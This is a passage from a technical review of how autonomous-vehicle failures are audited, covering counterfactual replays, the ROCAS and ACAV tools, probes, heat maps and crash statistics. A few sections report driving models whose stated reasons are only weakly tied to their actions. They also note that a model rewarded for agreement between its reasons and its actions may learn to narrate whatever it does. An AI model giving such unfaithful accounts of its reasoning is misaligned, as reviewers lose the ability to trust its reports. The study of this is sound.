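where *x* is the sensor data, *P* is perception, *R* is prediction and *L* is planning. The auditor first runs the chain unchanged to check that the failure recurs. In the next run, the reference labels *p*\* replace *p*, and prediction and planning run as before. If the vehicle now drives correctly, the failure depended on the perception error. If it still fails, the auditor replaces *r* with a corrected forecast *r*\* and runs planning alone.

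For the Tempe crash, the auditor would do one run in which the later modules receive a steady "pedestrian" label, and another in which the labels stay wrong but the tracker keeps its history. If both runs avoid the crash, the failure depended on both the wrong labels and the lost history.

The test also has practical weaknesses. A planner trained on slightly noisy object lists may behave strangely when it gets a perfect one. Replacing a forecast with the path the other person actually took, which is the obvious correction, gives the planner information that no prediction module could have had. Once the vehicle acts differently, the result depends on how well a simulator models everyone else's reactions.

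A component can also be faulty even if correcting it doesn't prevent the failure. Suppose perception misses a cyclist, and the planner has a separate bug that makes it ignore cyclists. The collision still happens if only one of them is corrected, so an auditor who replaces one component at a time will clear both. Auditors can catch this by replacing components in pairs, but the number of runs grows quickly. Ten components give 10 single replacements and 45 pairs.

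### ROCAS and the search for a setting

Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ROCAS*, automated a version of this test that changes settings instead of module outputs. ROCAS takes a recorded accident and searches for two things, the object outside the vehicle that triggered it and the software setting that allowed it to happen:

1. Replay the 30 seconds before the accident in a simulator.
2. Leave the software alone and change the surroundings until the accident stops. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies and combines its best attempts, looks for the smallest change that works.
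3. Compare the messages between modules in the two runs and find the module that diverged first.
4. Restore the surroundings and change that module's settings until the accident stops again.

In the last step, the vehicle's driving before the accident has to stay almost the same. Otherwise the search could prevent every accident by keeping the car parked.

In one type of accident, Baidu's open-source driving software Apollo hit a car moving at 0.98 metres per second. Apollo treated anything slower than 0.99 as stationary. ROCAS found that the collision disappeared if the other car moved at 1.2 metres per second, and also if the threshold dropped to 0.5.

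For the comparison in step 3, ROCAS calculates how much of each message differs between the two runs. Suppose a planning message contains a lane number and a list of four path points. If the lane is the same and two of the points differ, the difference is (0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.25. Some differences are only noise, so the program looks for a sudden jump in the difference and traces it back from the control commands to the earliest module involved. Restricting the search to one module excluded about 86% of Apollo's 1,114 settings on average. Without that restriction, the search found no answer in 12 hours.

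The team tested ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents whose causes earlier research had confirmed. They sorted the accidents into 12 types and found the responsible setting for 10. In the other two types, no setting could have prevented the accident because the software lacked the necessary feature, such as a way to avoid being hit from the side. Three of the types account for 116 of the 144 accidents, so the test was less varied than one might expect from the total.

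A bigger problem is that ROCAS can attribute a failure only to something it can change. In another type of accident, a research system called LAV stopped because it responded to the wrong traffic light. LAV brakes when a network's estimated probability that it should brake exceeds 0.1, and ROCAS prevented the stop by raising that threshold to 0.9. With that setting, a car would drive through a real red light if the network's estimate was only 0.8. The team tested its changes on 200 further cases, and the new settings did better than the old ones in all of these tests. But those cases were slight variations on the original accidents, so they are weak evidence about ordinary red lights. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a person still has to work out why a setting mattered, and that ROCAS can help tune a setting but not fix the underlying problem.

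Earlier tools of this kind were mostly for drones. As Feng and colleagues describe it, MAYDAY follows a prebuilt map of how a drone's controllers depend on each other and can narrow an accident down to a block of control code. It relies on knowledge of those controllers, so it can't analyse perception or other learned components. In end-to-end systems, ROCAS can find the triggering object but not a responsible module.

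### ACAV and the evidence already in the recording

*ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) analyses an accident without re-running it. The program first discards stretches of the recorded messages between modules that are unrelated to the crash. On 110 simulated Apollo accidents, this removed 62% of the recording and kept 94% of the relevant frames. The program then uses rules from California's driver handbook and traffic laws to identify risky moments.

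At each of those moments, it draws a graph with time on one axis and distance along the planned path on the other. Suppose another car will occupy the stretch from 20 to 25 metres ahead between two and three seconds from now. This appears on the graph as a rectangle. A plan to continue at 10 metres per second is a line that reaches 20 metres at two seconds, so it enters the rectangle.

The program draws one set of rectangles from the vehicle's predictions and another from what the other road users went on to do. It then checks for five kinds of error in order:

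- The vehicle had marked the other road user as one to ignore.
- The plan avoided the predicted rectangle but hit the real one, so the prediction was wrong.
- The plan hit a rectangle after a risky decision, such as overtaking at a junction.
- The decision was reasonable, but the planned speed left too little room.
- The plan was safe, but the vehicle skidded or otherwise failed to follow it.

ACAV found at least one of these in 103 of the 110 accidents. It found 264 in total, an average of more than two and a half for each of those accidents, which suggests that they often had no single root cause. Every accident took place in rain or snow, so the vehicle had failed to follow its plan in all 103, and that cause doesn't help an engineer tell the accidents apart.

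To test ACAV against known causes, the team injected eight different faults into Apollo and collected 1,206 more accidents. They took the longest-lasting error in each accident as the main cause, and it matched the injected fault in 1,064 cases, or 88%. In 105 of the 142 misses, ACAV had found several closely connected errors. For example, overtaking too readily also made the car go faster and skid.

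Duration is a doubtful measure of importance, since in Tempe the delay before braking lasted one second and the label changes lasted about four. ACAV also evaluates predictions in hindsight, so if another driver suddenly turns without signalling, it will report a wrong prediction even though no reasonable system would have predicted the turn. None of its five categories covers missed objects, so an auditor has to look for those separately.

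### Twelve incidents at Volvo

Engineers can rerun a simulated accident, but when a real mining truck stops, they may have only the ticket and the recording. Seegers and colleagues set out to handle this case at Volvo Autonomous Solutions using several language-model agents, which they call analysts, without reconstructing or rerunning the incident.

The workflow first separates the observed symptoms in the ticket from the reporter's theory about the cause. Every analyst receives the symptoms, but only one receives the theory and has to look for evidence both for and against it. Ordinary programs then find the last normal moment and the first error in the recording and extract unusual signals, which a language model condenses into a timeline. The other analysts use that timeline but work independently of one another. One builds a fault tree, a diagram of the conditions that could combine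 to produce the symptom. Another looks for alternative explanations, a third follows the messages through the code, and a fourth checks recent code changes. The system merges matching explanations and ranks an explanation higher if several analysts reached it independently.

Seegers and colleagues tested this on 12 incidents that Volvo's engineers had already solved, using the code as it was just before each fix. The faulty file appeared among the top three explanations in 10 of the 12 incidents, compared with 8 for a single agent with the same model and tools. The median cost per incident was $8.69, compared with $0.94 for the single agent. They acknowledge that the two-incident gap could be due to chance variation between runs.

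Hiding the reporter's theory clearly helped in the ramp-edge incident, where the truck's search for drop-offs switched off above a certain speed. The reporter had noticed the truck briefly speeding and blamed the speed control. All three of the single agent's explanations followed that theory and missed the fault. An analyst who knew about the speeding but not the theory found the fault, but no other analyst did, so the system ranked the correct explanation third. But in another incident, the reporter's theory led to the right answer, and only the analyst who had received it found that answer.

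Two Volvo engineers, who knew the actual fixes, rated every explanation from 1 to 5. One accepted at least one of the top three explanations in 9 incidents, and the other in only 4. The success rate would have been either 75% or 33% if only one of them had done the rating.

The two engineers disagreed less than those figures suggest. The stricter one accepted nothing that the other rejected and scored explanations about half a point lower on average. An explanation needed a 4 to be accepted, so small differences near that line had a large effect on the figures. A 4 meant that the explanation identified the defect but described its mechanism incompletely or partly wrongly. A 3 meant that it named the right subsystem or a real contributing factor, but not the defect. Choosing between a 3 and a 4 can require judging whether something is the cause or only part of it, the same problem as in Tempe.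 A company using such a system should probably have two people rate the explanations and report both results.

Finding the right file is easier to score, but it doesn't show that the explanation is correct. In three incidents the system named a file or module that the engineers had changed, yet both experts rejected its account of what went wrong. In another, both accepted the explanation even though none of the locations the system named matched the fix, which spanned 17 files.

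The study also provides little evidence about learned components. The engineers had fixed all 12 faults by changing code or configuration. For a trained network, the "faulty file" may just be the one that holds all its weights. The extraction programs look for unusual signals, and a network that returns a plausible wrong answer with high confidence may not produce any.

### Detected but mishandled

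For end-to-end systems, researchers often start by separating failures of detection from failures of response. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* for DiffusionDrive, a research network that plans from camera images. They ran it in a closed-loop simulator in which another vehicle blocks its path or approaches from the front or side. DiffusionDrive detected the other vehicle but still crashed in 27.8% of runs, and crashed without detecting it in 1.2%, so it had detected the vehicle in 95.9% of the collisions.

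The other vehicle counts as detected if the network detected it at least half the time while it was between 5 and 35 metres away. This is a generous definition, but raising the requirement to 70% of the time still gives a similar result, 89.3%. A second network, SparseDrive, had detected the threat in 95.8% of its collisions. Seyam and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in planning and attribute it to training data with too few dangerous situations.

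Such a split can miss perception errors, as the Tempe crash shows. Uber's car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, so by this measure the crash would count as a planning failure, even though the system kept changing her label and losing her motion history. A box in the right place doesn't show that the network correctly estimated the object's speed or likely path.

In a modular system, an auditor could test whether the planner is at fault by giving it a corrected object list. Inside a jointly trained network, the planning layers receive vectors of learned features, and nobody knows what the correct vector would be. Seyam and colleagues built something close to a substitute by training a small network to turn a true description of the scene into features the planning layers could use. They used it to search for dangerous scenes, and the full DiffusionDrive collided in 26 of the 50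 scenes the search produced. But the small network learned partly by imitating DiffusionDrive's features. If those features leave out something important, the small network may leave it out too, so a crash when using it doesn't prove the planning layers are at fault.

The best evidence for the planning explanation comes from retraining. The team froze the perception layers and retrained only parts of the planning layers on those 50 scenes and ordinary driving data. The benchmark's weighted collision rate fell from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive and from 28.0% to 12.2% for SparseDrive. The existing features must therefore have contained enough information to avoid many of the collisions. This doesn't show that the original fault was in the planning layers, because retraining one part of a network can compensate for a weakness in another. The team did not report retraining perception alone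 for comparison, and about half the collisions remained.

In *CorrectAD*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use a model that handles both images and text to classify an end-to-end planner's failures by cause. They then generate training scenes to match the diagnosis, and report correcting 62.5% of failures on a public dataset. This is useful to a developer, but extra training on similar scenes might correct a failure even if the diagnosis was wrong.

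### When a failure needs two faults

One of the ROCAS accidents shows that a failure may have no single root cause when two faults combine. LAV stopped suddenly in a roundabout with a red truck ahead. Its network gave a braking probability of about 0.2, when it should have been close to zero, and the software braked at anything above 0.1. Feng and colleagues found that either removing the truck or raising the threshold to 0.5 prevented the stop.

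| | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No truck, probability near 0 | Drives on | Drives on |
| Red truck, probability about 0.2 | Stops | Drives on |

The car stops only if the network misreads the truck and the threshold is low. Correcting either one removes the failure, so both pass the test for a cause. ROCAS reports the threshold because it can adjust settings but not weights. A tool that could retrain the network but not change the settings would have reported the network instead.

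The word "earliest" in the definition doesn't settle the matter either, because it could refer to the order of events during the drive or over the whole project. During the drive, the network produced its output before the software compared it with the threshold. But an engineer may have chosen the threshold before anyone trained that version of the network. In Tempe, the earliest fault might have been a wrong label or the decision months before to put only one person in the car.

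Sometimes one condition is a fault and the other is not. In one of the Volvo incidents, engineers tested a truck's rollover protection by tilting its trailer with the dump body raised, and the truck correctly stopped. After a remote restart, it finished dumping with the trailer still at the same angle. The restart had created a new safety check that reported a safe angle until a short timer ran out, and the truck finished before then. The hazard required both the tilt and the restart, but the tilt was part of the test and operators have to be able to restart trucks, so the safety check is the part that needs repair.

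LAV's two faults are harder to separate, so an auditor should report both and say what each correction would do in other situations. Raising the threshold is quick, but it could make the car slower to brake for real red lights, and the network would still respond to red trucks. Retraining might remove that response but leave the threshold so low that another small misreading would stop the car. Feng and colleagues suggest that the truck, seen from that angle, shared some features with a red light. Their experiment removed the whole truck, so it can't show whether the network responded to its colour, its shape or its position in the image.

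## Finding out what the network responded to

Suppose a vehicle stops behind another car at a crossing while a pedestrian crosses. Its network may have responded to the pedestrian, or only to the brake lights of the car in front. The vehicle stops in the same place either way, so an auditor who compares the drive with reference labels will pass the network in both cases. But if the network responded only to the brake lights, it may not stop for a pedestrian when there is no car in front.

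Auditors therefore have reason to examine correct decisions as well as failures. For a failure such as LAV's stop behind the red truck, they also need to know which feature of the truck triggered the stop, so that the developer can choose training scenes that will remove the response.

### Braking because the brake light is on

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) illustrate the problem by comparing two networks trained to copy a human driver. One gets a view of the road, and the other also gets a view of the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both make few errors on recorded drives, but the second network drives badly on the road because it has learned to brake when the light is on.

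Such a rule survives training because it is right in almost every frame of braking. A three-second stop recorded at ten frames a second contains 30 frames in which the driver is braking. The light is already on in all of them except the first, so the rule "brake if the light is on" is right in 29 of the 30. On the road, the network has to start braking itself, but the light is off until it does, so it never starts.

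In this kind of failure, called *causal confusion*, a network copies an expert but mistakes something that accompanies the expert's actions for their cause. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause, because it makes the driver brake, which turns on the light.

The typical symptom is that a network given more information drives worse. De Haan and colleagues reproduce another team's results from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which compared two networks of the same design. The network that also received the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better on held-out recordings, with an error of 0.83 against 0.99. But when it drove, it went about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, although the collision counts varied a lot between runs. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous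 Driving* (2021) mentions a related fault, the *inertia problem*. A car that is stationary in one recorded frame is nearly always stationary in the next, so a network that relies on the car's speed may stay stopped after the lights turn green.

A test can reward the same shortcut. In a 2023 evaluation by Dauner and colleagues, the planner with the best open-loop score was given only its own motion and the centre line of the route. A car travelling steadily at 15 metres per second will usually be about 45 metres further on after three seconds, whatever is around it, so a planner can score well on most recorded scenes without using its cameras.

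Newer models may still have this problem. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Song and colleagues in which driving models could still plan well after training without camera images, but planned worse when the researchers removed the background information that the models received as text. The paper's own tests on four other models are more encouraging on this point. Blanking the cameras changed the planned paths much more than rewriting the models' stated reasons did, so those models do use the images, although the tests don't show that they use the right objects in the images.

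To settle the question, someone has to change either the light or the braking without changing the other. Reading more logs of the same kind won't help, because the two occur together in all of them. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network to drive with any subset of its inputs switched off, then used expert answers or trial drives to find the subset that worked. There are 2ⁿ subsets of *n* inputs, so 20 inputs give more than a million. After a mission, the auditor usually has one trained network and one recording, and needs less demanding methods.

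### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that had the most influence on an output. The simplest version uses the gradient,

*gᵢ* = |∂*y*/∂*xᵢ*|,

where *y* is the network's braking score and *xᵢ* is the brightness of pixel *i*. If raising a pixel's brightness by 0.01 changes the score by 0.002, its gradient is 0.2. A program can compute the gradients for all the pixels in one backward pass through the network, so an auditor can produce maps for thousands of recorded decisions.

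The gradient measures the effect of very small changes, which can hide an obvious cause. Suppose a network's braking score is the sum of a pedestrian signal and a brake-light signal, capped at 1, and both signals are 1. Slightly weakening either signal leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero. The map would be dark over the pedestrian and the brake lights, even though the network would not have braked without at least one of them. A bright area on LAV's truck would show where the network responded, but not whether it responded to the truck's colour or its shape.

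Some maps are misleading in a more basic way, because they depend little on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested several kinds of map for this flaw in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In one test they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the map each time. In the other they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could learn no real connection between image and label. A map that explains a trained network should look different in both cases.

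Plain gradients passed the test, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed when the researchers randomised the layers nearest the output. Those maps looked much like what an edge detector produces, a simple program that outlines shapes without any training. An auditor who sees a crisp outline of a pedestrian on a heat map could therefore be misled into thinking that the network responded to her, when the map would have outlined her whether or not it did.

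The first test needs only the weights, so an auditor should run it on the release under review before relying on any heat map. A map that passes depends on the training, but it may not show what caused a particular decision. Heat maps therefore seem best suited to suggesting what to test next.

### Editing the recorded scene

The more direct test is to remove one object from the recorded images, or alter one of its properties, then run the network again and compare the outputs. The Motional researchers did a physical version of this test when they took away the traffic cone and found that the car still stopped.

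The figures below are invented. They concern a vehicle that braked on a clear road with a red truck ahead.

| Version of the recorded scene | Braking probability |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.82 |
| Truck removed | 0.11 |
| Truck recoloured grey | 0.16 |
| Truck moved to the next lane, still red | 0.77 |
| Patch of empty road erased and filled in again | 0.80 |

Removing the truck lowers the probability by 0.71, and recolouring it lowers the probability by 0.66, so nearly all of the effect depends on the colour. The position matters little. The last row is a control in which the editing software repaints an empty area. If that had also lowered the probability to 0.2, the auditor would have learned only that the network reacts to retouched images. A sensible next step would be to colour other vehicles red in other recordings to find out whether the response is consistent.

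Removing an object cleanly from driving footage takes some work. Manalu and colleagues removed objects cited in driving models' explanations of their actions. They found each object with a detector, traced its outline through every frame and camera view, corrected the outlines by hand, and used software to fill in the background. For one model, 157 objects required 1,332 outlines, more than eight each. The team chose the editing software by asking five people to rate samples from three programs. The highest-rated program averaged 4.61 out of 5, against 3.65 and 3.40, apparently because it also removed shadows, reflections and glare. The team discarded edits that left such traces, because a network may still respond to the red glow of a tail light after the car has been removed.

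The procedure keeps the vehicle's recorded motion unchanged, which is a problem when the model has learned to rely on that motion. If the vehicle began to slow for a pedestrian before the edited frames start, the speed readings still reflect her presence. The model may keep braking after the edit because it was already braking. An auditor can reduce this problem by starting the edits just before the vehicle first reacted.

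The test can also miss cues that are redundant. At the crossing, if the pedestrian and the brake lights are each enough to make the vehicle stop, it will still stop when the auditor removes only one of them. The auditor therefore also has to remove both together, as with a pair of faulty components.

### Probing the activations

The third method looks for a concept inside the network. A *probe* is a small classifier that an auditor trains on the network's internal activations. For the concept "pedestrian", the auditor collects recorded frames with and without pedestrians, runs the network on them, and saves the activations *h* from one layer. The probe then computes

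*p* = σ(*v* · *h* + *b*),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets *v* and *b* so that *p* is high when a pedestrian is present. The network's own weights stay fixed. If the probe works on missions it wasn't trained on, the layer contains information about pedestrians.

A probe could have helped in the Cruise case, where the software briefly detected a woman's legs but never classified her as a person. If a probe had found "person" in the activations, that would have meant the information was inside the network and a later stage lost it. If it had found nothing, the network may not have extracted the information, though a simple probe can miss a concept that the network stores in a complicated form.

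A probe's accuracy needs a baseline. If 5% of frames contain a pedestrian, a probe that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time. The auditor should report how many pedestrians the probe found and how many false alarms it gave, and compare these counts with those from a probe trained on the same network with random weights. Random layers preserve much of the image, so a probe may do fairly well on a network that has learned nothing.

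A network can represent a concept without using it. In the dashboard example, probes would probably find both the pedestrian and the indicator light in the activations, but the auditor wouldn't know which of them controls the brake. The auditor can test this by changing the activations along the direction *v*, so that the probe's output goes from "pedestrian" to "no pedestrian", and checking whether the braking score changes. This test has the same weakness as editing the input, because the altered activations may be unlike any that the network would produce from a real scene. Motional's concept layer partly avoided the problem of concepts being represented but not used, because the planner's decisions had to pass through that layer.

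### Reasons in the model's own words

Some recent driving models are *vision-language-action models*, which take in camera images and text and produce both a written account of their reasoning and a path for the vehicle. If the log contains the sentence "slowing for the pedestrian in the crosswalk", an auditor might be able to skip probes and the other methods above, but only if the sentence was connected to the vehicle's slowing.

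Manalu and colleagues tested this by rewriting the reason. They kept the images the same, gave a model an altered version of its own reasoning, and let it produce a new path. In one kind of edit, a reason for moving left around a truck became a reason for moving right. A path may shift a little after any change of wording, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

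Δ = *d*(changed meaning) − *d*(paraphrase),

where *d* is the distance between the new path and the original one. To take invented numbers, if reversing the reason moves the path by 0.6 metres and paraphrasing it moves the path by 0.5 metres, only 0.1 metres is due to the meaning. Across four models, including two from NVIDIA's Alpamayo family, the effect of changing the meaning was small compared with the effect of blanking the cameras. The researchers conclude that the stated reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving.

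In *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed the sensor inputs of Alpamayo-R1 and found that its path deviated 5.3 times as much when its stated reason changed as when it didn't. This need not contradict the result from Manalu and colleagues, because a large disturbance could change both the reason and the path without either affecting the other, much as the hazard in the dashboard example produces both the braking and the light. Manalu and colleagues changed the reason alone, so their result is better evidence about what determines the path. A sudden change in the stated reason is still an easily checked sign that the path may have changed too, so an auditor can use it to pick out recordings for review.

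The sign will miss some cases. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) found that changes in the Alpamayo models' reasoning were only weakly correlated with changes in their paths. The path could deviate a long way with little change in the reasoning, and the reasoning could also change without much effect on the path.

Developers are trying to make a model's stated reasoning match its path. *Commit2Drive* (2026) describes training methods that reward this match, but it also reports that audits often find the reasoning weakly connected to the path or unsupported by the scene. Better driving doesn't necessarily bring better explanations. *Drive the Thoughts* cites a human evaluation of the Alpamayo models in which further training with reinforcement learning often improved the paths while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

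A model rewarded for agreement between its reasons and its actions can earn the reward by learning to describe whatever path it was going to take. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) argues that such agreement is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation, and checks each step from the observation to the action. If a vehicle reports a pedestrian and stops, its words and actions agree even if there was no pedestrian.

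#### What a logged reason is good for

A stated reason can still help a reviewer, as a test of general-purpose models showed in September 2026. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) had four models drive a Toyota Corolla through a 127-metre course of cones in a car park, with a safety driver ready to brake. The models probably had no special training in driving. Each command included a steering direction, a speed, a duration and a short free-text reason. The companies behind these models don't release the models' full reasoning, so the researchers added the reason field to have some record of how a model interpreted the situation when it acted.

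Only one of the 11 attempts succeeded, and it was made by GPT-6 Astra. Ramabadran and colleagues say the models' reasons made it much easier to sort the failures. In eight attempts, the model misread which side of a line of cones the lane was on. In the two failed attempts that got furthest, the models read the scene roughly correctly but committed to a plan too early. Slow responses and the car's limited steering contributed to several failures. Many of these failures would have looked alike from the commands alone, since when a car goes straight on at a bend, the model may have misread the cones or turned too late.

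GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts show the limits of trusting a model's stated reason. On its second attempt, it explained that the car was between green cones on the left and red ones on the right, then drove over the cone line. Colour didn't mark the sides of the course, and the model identified this mistake itself when asked to reflect. It began its third attempt by saying it would ignore the colours, but then sent two commands to go straight and failed at the same place.

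Ramabadran and colleagues think the model understood its mistake but couldn't use that understanding to change its steering. The colours may also never have been the real cause. To test this, an auditor could recolour the cones in the recorded frames, ask for a new command several times, and see whether the steering changes. The benchmark had only one independent trial per model, so it can't show how common either problem is, and the researchers didn't test whether the reasons influenced the commands. The most reliable parts of a logged reason are those an auditor can check against other data, such as a claim that the steering has reached its target.

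### Explanations and the people who read them

Even an accurate explanation is only useful if it helps a reviewer find faults. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, adapted a procedure that the US Army devised in the 1970s to review training exercises. A facilitator takes one reviewer through seven steps:

1. Define the rules of the review.
2. Explain what the AI system was trying to achieve.
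3. Ask what should happen next.
4. Show what happened, and ask the reviewer to describe it.
5. Ask why it happened, then show the system's explanation.
6. Ask what the reviewer would change, and whether they would let the system make such decisions for them.
7. After repeating steps 3 to 6 for each set of decisions, ask what went well and what went badly overall.

The reviewer has to commit to an expectation and a theory before seeing the explanation. This should make the reviewer less likely to be swayed by a plausible explanation. For the same reason, it makes sense to hide the reporter's theory from most of the analysts in Volvo's workflow.

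Dodge and colleagues first tried the procedure with 11 students, who reviewed a system playing a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Many said the procedure kept their thinking organised, but there was no comparison group. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues added a comparison group in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (2022). They randomly assigned 65 people who knew such games, but had no background in AI, to look for ten known faults with or without the procedure. Both groups saw the same explanation, a diagram of the moves the system had considered and what it predicted would follow. In one fault, the system predicted two new units from a building that could produce only one.

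| | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 32 |
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Average share of the ten faults found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Average share of reports that were real faults | 17.9% | 11.6% |

People using the procedure found nearly three times as many faults. The paper also describes them as almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when read as a ratio of probabilities. The group with the procedure also spent longer on the task, could label the problems they found, and had to finish one part of the diagram before moving to another. The experiment can't separate the effect of the questions from the effects of these differences.

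The low scores matter as much as the gap for anyone planning to give explanations to safety reviewers. People who had the explanation but no procedure missed 92% of the faults, and those with both missed more than three quarters. The researchers had exaggerated some faults to make them easier to notice and told everyone in advance that the system would lose, which could itself affect how reviewers judge its decisions. But sessions lasted only two hours and the participants were new to the task, so trained auditors might do considerably better.

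The diagram also had an advantage over a driving model's stated reasons, because it showed predictions that the system had used to choose its moves. An impossible prediction was therefore a fault in the system. If a reviewer finds a false statement in a driving model's reasoning, the fault may be only in the commentary. To learn whether the statement affected the driving, the reviewer has to edit the scene or the reason and re-run the model.

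*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) describes a later tool that replays a mission from the human's and the AI agent's viewpoints side by side and lets the reviewer question a language model about it. In the paper's example, the agent keeps chopping wood after the team has enough to build a house, and the reviewer asks which phase of its decision tree the agent was in. The language model can answer from a time-stamped log of events because the agent follows a tree of readable rules. For a learned driving network, the same tool could report what the vehicle did and when, but any explanation of why would need support from tests on the network itself.

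## What past missions show statistically

Suppose a vehicle drives past a road worker holding up a stop sign, and tests on the recorded frames suggest that its network does not respond to hand-held signs. From one recording, the auditor can't tell whether this happens at every such sign or at one in 10,000. To estimate the rate, the auditor counts *encounters*, the times any vehicle in the fleet met a hand-held stop sign, and then counts the failures, if any, among them.

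### When the record is clean

Say reviewers check 10,000 other encounters and find that the vehicle stopped every time. The failure rate could still be above zero. If vehicles fail in a share *p* of encounters, and each encounter is independent of the others, the chance of *n* clean ones in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor finds the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

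For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which leaves

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the *rule of three*, 10,000 encounters without a failure give a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures in that many encounters would be less than 5%. A fleet that meets 2,000 hand-held signs a day could run through about four a week and still be consistent with this record.

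The bound depends on the number of independent observations. If the 10,000 encounters came from 500 roadworks that vehicles passed 20 times each, and the vehicles always responded the same way at a given site, the auditor has only 500 independent observations. The bound is then 3/500, or 60 in 10,000. If reviewers notice only half of all failures, the bound for 10,000 independent encounters doubles to 6 in 10,000. The bound also applies only to the kinds of encounter in the record. If all the recorded encounters took place in daylight, it would not cover a failure that occurs only at night.

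### From encounters to miles

Regulators and companies usually count miles driven. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that an autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

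That minimum assumes no deaths. If deaths do occur, the fleet must record enough of them to estimate the death rate reliably. The standard deviation of a count of *x* deaths is about √*x*, so a 95% interval extends either side of the estimate by a fraction of roughly 1.96/√*x*. Narrowing this to 20% either side takes 96 deaths. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results for deaths and for more common events.

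| What the miles have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below that of human drivers (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

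They concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving before release. Their figures assumed a small test fleet, and Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, noted that 10,000 vehicles could cover the minimum distance in six weeks.

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, and El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts its pace at about 50 million a quarter, so it should have passed the minimum of 275 million in July. This does not settle the question about deaths, because Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result, and it does not publish deaths as a separate category. A single death would raise the minimum to about 435 million miles. At 50 million a quarter, 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years, though the fleet is growing.

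Serious injuries are common enough to compare with the rate for human drivers. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. In three of its five areas it has had no such crashes, so the rule of three applies there.

| Area | Miles driven | Upper bound per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
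| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Atlanta's clean record is therefore compatible with a rate above the human one. Whether Austin's upper bound falls below the human rate depends on the type of interval used. The rule of three puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side. An ordinary two-sided 95% interval puts 2.5% on each side, which changes the 3 to 3.7 and raises Austin's bound to about 0.175, just above the human rate.

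Tesla's smaller fleet provides less evidence about safety. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reports that the company announced the 10-million-mile total in December 2026 without making clear whether it included supervised driving. Even if every mile had been driverless and free of serious injuries, the upper bound on the serious-injury rate would be 0.3 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.21 across Waymo's areas.

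A fleet can also have a low crash rate while repeating the same fault. In November 2026 California suspended Waymo's driverless freeway operations over what its motor vehicle department called "recurring incursions" into restricted areas. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* describes one vehicle that drove into a construction zone and another that tried to overtake police officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo's published comparison counts crashes on surface streets, so a freeway incursion that hurt nobody would not affect it. To judge this behaviour, an auditor needs to know how many closed or controlled roads the vehicles approached and how many they entered.

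Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because analysing each release separately would give less certain results. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect, but an auditor who suspects that an update introduced a fault has to analyse the releases separately.

### Comparing two releases

In an invented example, vehicles running one release drove past a hand-held stop sign in 2 of 20,000 encounters, and vehicles running the next release did so in 9 of 20,000. The rate rose from 1 to 4.5 in 10,000, but with so few events the difference could be due to chance.

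To test this, the auditor takes the total of 11 events as given. If both releases had the same failure rate, each event would be equally likely to fall in either period, like a coin toss. The chance that 9 or more of the 11 fall in the second period is

(55 + 11 + 1) / 2¹¹ = 67/2,048 = 0.033.

Each number in brackets is the number of ways to choose which 9, 10 or 11 of the events fall in the second period. A result this lopsided would occur by chance about once in 30 times, which is moderate evidence that the new release is worse. If the auditor would have been just as interested in an improvement, the calculation must also include equally lopsided results in the other direction, which doubles the probability to 0.065.

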